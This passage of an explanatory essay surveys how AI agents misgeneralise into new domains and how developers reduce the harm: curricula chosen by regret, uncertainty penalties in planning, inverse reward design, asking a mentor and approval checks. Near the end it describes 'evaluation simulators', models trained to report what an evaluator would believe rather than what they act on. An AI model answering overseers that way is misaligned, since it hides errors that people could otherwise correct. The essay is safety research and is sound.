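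Anthropic's comparison is a judgement, not a calculation of this kind. The company rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for its earlier models. The report covers models that act against their intended values and explicitly excludes harm from "honest mistakes", so applying it to false beliefs goes beyond its scope. But more access and less supervision increase the harm from an honest mistake in the same way.

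A company doesn't have to give a better agent more power, and it would get the full benefit of the agent's accuracy by keeping it in the same job as its predecessor. But companies often decide how far to trust an agent from its record. A firm might let an agent make payments after a year of faultless filing, even though that work never tested the agent's beliefs about payments. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first used the model internally. The most worrying behaviour then came to light during complex internal use, not in the company's tests.

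## What makes errors less dangerous in a new domain?

The expected loss from an error depends on how often it changes what the agent does, how much harm follows, and how often nobody catches it in time. Developers can try to reduce all three. Better training leaves fewer errors that matter in a new domain, and cautious planning makes the remaining ones less likely to lead to drastic actions. An agent that asks for help at the right moment gives someone a chance to catch the error before it causes harm.

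### Training on more varied situations

The most direct way to remove an error that is harmless in training is to change the training so that the error lowers the agent's score. The taxi network trained on random walks handled detours that the one trained on shortest routes failed on. CoinRun agents ran past the coin much less often once 2% of their training levels had it in a random place, though 2% isn't always enough.

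In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going there earned almost as much reward as looking for the cheese. They first used the standard method, domain randomisation, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture. The mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for 1% of the levels to have the cheese off the dish.

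Rare levels have little effect because they barely change the average score. If the cheese is worth 1 point and is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best average score can therefore produce this mouse. In mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the same mouse may lose nearly the whole point every time.

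Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that chooses training levels by regret, which is how much worse the agent does than it could. A second program looks for levels with high regret, and training concentrates on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more of those levels until its behaviour changes. If the mouse's average regret is at most 0.01 on the worst mixture of levels the second program could choose, its average regret is at most 0.01 on every other mixture of those levels, including the one the mouse meets in use.

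In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner. The strongest version, which could edit levels and knew the best possible score in each, worked in all three games tested, even when only one level in 100,000 was of the revealing kind. But when it had to estimate the best scores, it did worse than domain randomisation in a game with keys and chests, because it misidentified which levels had high regret. Developers of real agents rarely know the best possible score, and they also need a training environment that can produce the revealing situations and reward the agent correctly in them.

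WAKER, the method in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, applies a similar idea to world models by gathering data where the model is probably worst. It trains several copies of the component that predicts what happens next and uses their disagreement as an estimate of error. For about one episode in five it picks an environment at random, and otherwise it favours environments with a high estimated error. It needs no reward, so developers can decide later what the agent should do. The theory behind it limits the regret on any later task to

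[4γ / (1 − γ)²] × the model's average error in its worst environment

where the average covers the situations that an agent would reach if it sought out the model's mistakes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a 1% error gives a limit of 396 points when at most 100 are available. The formula therefore identifies which error to reduce but guarantees very little, and the case for WAKER rests on experiments.

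| Test | Environments chosen at random | WAKER |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, worst 10% of runs | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Block tasks with one more block than in training, average | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Walking robot, worst 10% of runs | 749 | 818 |
| Walking robot on rougher ground than in training, average over tasks | 603 | 660 |

Both methods trained for six days, so the gains came from the choice of data rather than longer training. Average performance in familiar environments didn't drop. Collecting data only in the hardest environment was a poor substitute, scoring 0.24 on the sorting task. WAKER also depends on good exploration within each environment. When the agent acted at random instead, its sorting score was close to zero.

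No training can cover everything, as Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. A robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop has no evidence about whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Its developers can add vases to the training, but not every object the robot will encounter, some of which don't exist yet.

### Penalising uncertain plans

Since some errors will remain, developers can make a planner avoid the plans most likely to depend on them. The standard example is the method of Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, for agents that learn from fixed recordings. The planner uses a reduced reward:

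reduced reward = predicted reward − λ × u

Here u is an estimate of how wrong the world model may be about this action in this situation, and λ sets how much weight the agent gives that estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that u usually comes from disagreement between copies of the model. It is meant to measure uncertainty caused by a lack of data, rather than real randomness such as the roll of a die.

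In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a familiar plan worth 10 points and 99 unfamiliar ones worth 8 each, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, it wrongly picks an unfamiliar plan about 90% of the time. Deducting 2 points from its estimate of every unfamiliar plan reduces that to about 0.3%. But if there were one unfamiliar plan instead of the 99, and it were really worth 11.5, the agent would choose it 93% of the time without the penalty and only 31% with it.

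Yu and colleagues prove that, on average, a policy earns at least its value under the reduced reward. The proof requires that u is never smaller than the model's real error, but in practice they estimate u with rules of thumb. It also requires a large λ. With rewards of up to 1 and a γ of 0.99, their most general version sets λ at 99, so a 1% error in predicting the next state carries a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest reward available. An agent with that setting would hardly ever try anything uncertain. A smaller λ lets the agent take useful risks, but the guarantee no longer holds.

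MOPO outperformed earlier methods on a standard set of tests and on two tasks that required going beyond the recordings. A related method, MOReL, ends an imagined plan when the uncertainty passes a fixed limit, whereas MOPO lets the agent take a few uncertain steps if they lead back to familiar situations. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train controllers for real robots. Caution still limits performance in recent work. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when its data include the expert's own decisions.

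The penalty also misses errors that all copies of the model share. In the Wall task, the recordings gave the wrong distance for each action. Several models trained on those recordings would probably have made the same wrong prediction, so the penalty would have been small where the planner needed a large one.

### The lava that nobody considered

A planner can also be wrong about what its designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot called Rob to reach a target. She expects Rob to meet only dirt paths and grass, so her reward favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then encounters lava and drives straight in, because Alice never thought of lava and her reward doesn't penalise it.

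Rob treats the stated reward as a complete account of what Alice wants. That belief is domain-bound: it leads to the right behaviour wherever there is only dirt and grass. Inverse reward design replaces it with a weaker one, that the stated reward produces good behaviour in the environment for which Alice wrote it. In symbols,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

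where β measures how good Alice is at choosing rewards. Since the training environment has no lava, Rob would have behaved there in the same way, and earned the same true reward, whether Alice hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. Her stated reward is therefore equally probable in all three cases, and Rob learns nothing from it about lava. Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* describes the example in these terms.

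Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 points and every step subtracts 1. The short route takes 6 steps and crosses 3 squares of lava, and the detour takes 10 steps on dirt. Rob thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points to Alice.

| Route | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −16 | 14 | 44 | 14 | −16 |
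| Detour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Being uncertain isn't enough, because Rob still drives into the lava if it maximises the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add risk-averse planning, which in this example means choosing the route with the best worst case, so Rob takes the detour. In their small simulated grids, combining uncertainty with risk-averse planning did much better than following the stated reward literally. The cautious robot avoided lava even when it had no lava detector, because the raw sensor readings looked different from those in training. The literal robot went to squares that one sensor registered as grass and another as the target, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

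But this method makes Rob avoid harmless novelties too. If the red squares were carpet, the detour would waste 4 points, and if there were no detour, Rob might never reach the target. The method also needs a set of possible true rewards to choose from. The later *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that one can assign a prior probability to each candidate and update it. That is easy for four kinds of terrain but much harder for everything a company might want from an agent on its servers.

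### Asking a mentor

It is wasteful for an agent to avoid everything unfamiliar, but trying something unfamiliar can be fatal. In a problem called Heaven or Hell, an agent must choose between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no agent can safely learn the answer by itself. Most theorems about learning rule out this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

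In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and give the agent a mentor, who shows it what to do when asked. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and remembers the answer. It also occasionally asks at random so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

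The method depends on an assumption called local generalisation, which limits the harm of reusing the mentor's advice from a past situation:

change in the chance of avoiding disaster ≤ L × distance between the two situations

Errors are less dangerous in a new domain when similar cases carry similar risks. For example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries much the same risk as a 3 mm one, so advice about the 3 mm spot is fairly safe to apply to the larger one. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, judging how similar two spots are by size alone would be misleading.

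Under this and some standard assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent eventually does almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), had proved only that such an agent avoids disaster, which it could do without achieving much. In the newer result, both the number of questions and the total regret relative to the mentor grow roughly as

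T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constant factors, an agent with n = 1 may ask in about 3% of a million steps. With n = 10 the figure is 53%, and it falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. Real situations usually need far more than ten measurements, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but gives no practical recipe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

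The theorem also requires a mentor who always answers, an agent that sees everything relevant to its situation, and a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has such a detector. Because the agent learns to match the mentor, it can also repeat the mentor's mistakes.

Plaut and Liaw proved a related result for an agent with no mentor. The agent can fall back on a safe option, such as doing nothing, and tries its trained policy only in situations fairly close to those in training. It extends that range for longer runs. The guarantee holds if rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar, but a sudden drop, like the edge of a cliff, would break it.

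### Asking for help in practice

Moving the coin in CoinRun is a good way to test whether an agent asks for help when it should, because the agent is competent and appears confident while it heads the wrong way. Plaut describes a 2026 experiment in which an agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The researchers compared several ways of deciding when to ask, including established detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The more sophisticated methods did no better than choosing levels at random and asking at the start.

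Two simple rules did best, with moderate success. Under one, the agent asked for help whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Under the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step. At 1% per step, the agent asks in 39% of levels that last 50 steps and 99% of those that last 500, so it mostly gets help when it has been stuck for a while. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun; if the wrong goal were destructive, help would come too late.

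Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because moving a small yellow coin is a much subtler change than researchers usually test. The agent also still runs and jumps as it did in training, so a detector may find little that looks wrong.

Language models have shown more promise. In a 2025 experiment that Plaut also describes, researchers gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools, and another model graded each result from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the agents that they could quit at any time raised safety by 0.17 points on average. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm, or lacked the information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. For the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, the gain in safety averaged 0.64. These results fit the behaviour of Anthropic's research model, which always gave up its broken exercise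 once it had permission.

The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit. The experiment also covered only one set of tasks. An instruction to quit when in doubt also doesn't help if the agent is certain it is right.

Some evidence suggests that the probabilities a language model assigns to its answers can help identify likely errors. Plaut and others tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that chat models' probabilities for their chosen answers poorly matched how often those answers were right. But answers with higher probabilities were more often correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. A developer could therefore use real cases to choose a probability threshold below which an agent must ask for help, though a threshold chosen in one domain may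 well be wrong in another.

### Asking the agent what it believes

People can also question an agent before it acts. For example, the owner of a server might ask the file-deleting agent whether it can restore what it deletes. If it says yes, the owner knows this is false and can correct it. This works only if the agent's answer reflects the belief it acts on.

Friedl and colleagues proved that correct feedback in training doesn't guarantee honest answers. It can also produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would consider true. For example, a model that learned to judge code from an engineer's verdicts might approve code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the model can learn, honest answers lose points, so every agent with the best possible score is a simulator.

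A simulator could be especially misleading about a false belief. If the owner asked about deleted files, it would say they are gone for good, because that is what the owner thinks, but it might then keep deleting files as if it could restore them. The owner could have corrected the error but would never hear about it.

The impossibility theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour alone and doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another, so it doesn't apply to methods that use a model's activations. It also assumes that the evaluator, though perfect in training, would make mistakes somewhere outside it. Under those conditions training may produce a simulator, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will, or how often. The theorem also makes the favourable assumption that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Even an honest answer helps only if somebody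 can tell that it is false, because an agent that sincerely misjudges something nobody has checked will pass its error on.

### Can caution fail, or go too far?

The main objection to asking for help is that the agent must first recognise that it needs it. A detector of unfamiliar situations is usually a trained network too, and it can fail in a new domain just as the agent does. It may miss a jammed wind gauge, for example, because "no wind" is an ordinary reading. Prediction error is another possible warning sign, but it turned out to be a poor predictor of which plans would fail.

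This is a good reason not to rely on a detector alone, but an imperfect detector can still be useful. If it catches half of the harmful mistakes that would otherwise get through, it halves the expected loss, as long as people don't respond by giving the agent more power. It is most useful when it fails in different situations from the agent, but a detector trained on the same data as the agent may fail in the same ones.

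Some checks work even when nobody recognises that the situation is unfamiliar. Suppose the file-deleting agent's developers add ordinary software that holds every deletion until a person approves it, however confident the agent is. As in the earlier example, letting through one bad deletion in a hundred instead of one in ten cuts the expected loss from $200 to $20 per task. If each approval costs $5 of somebody's time and the agent deletes something in 20% of its tasks, the approvals add only $1 per task.

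The other half of the objection is that a cautious agent may be useless. If the same agent had to ask before each of 300 commands in a task, the questions would cost $1,500 and could save only $200. The person answering might also start approving everything out of habit. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for the few kinds of action that could do lasting damage. This depends on the developers knowing which actions those are, and in an unfamiliar domain they may also mistake a damaging command for a harmless one.

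Plaut argues that one person could supervise many agents if they ask for help selectively, whereas constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. People may still answer too slowly, so an agent also needs something safe to do while it waits. A program that edits files can usually wait safely, but a car on a motorway can't just stop, so its developers have to work out a safe response in advance for situations they may not have foreseen.
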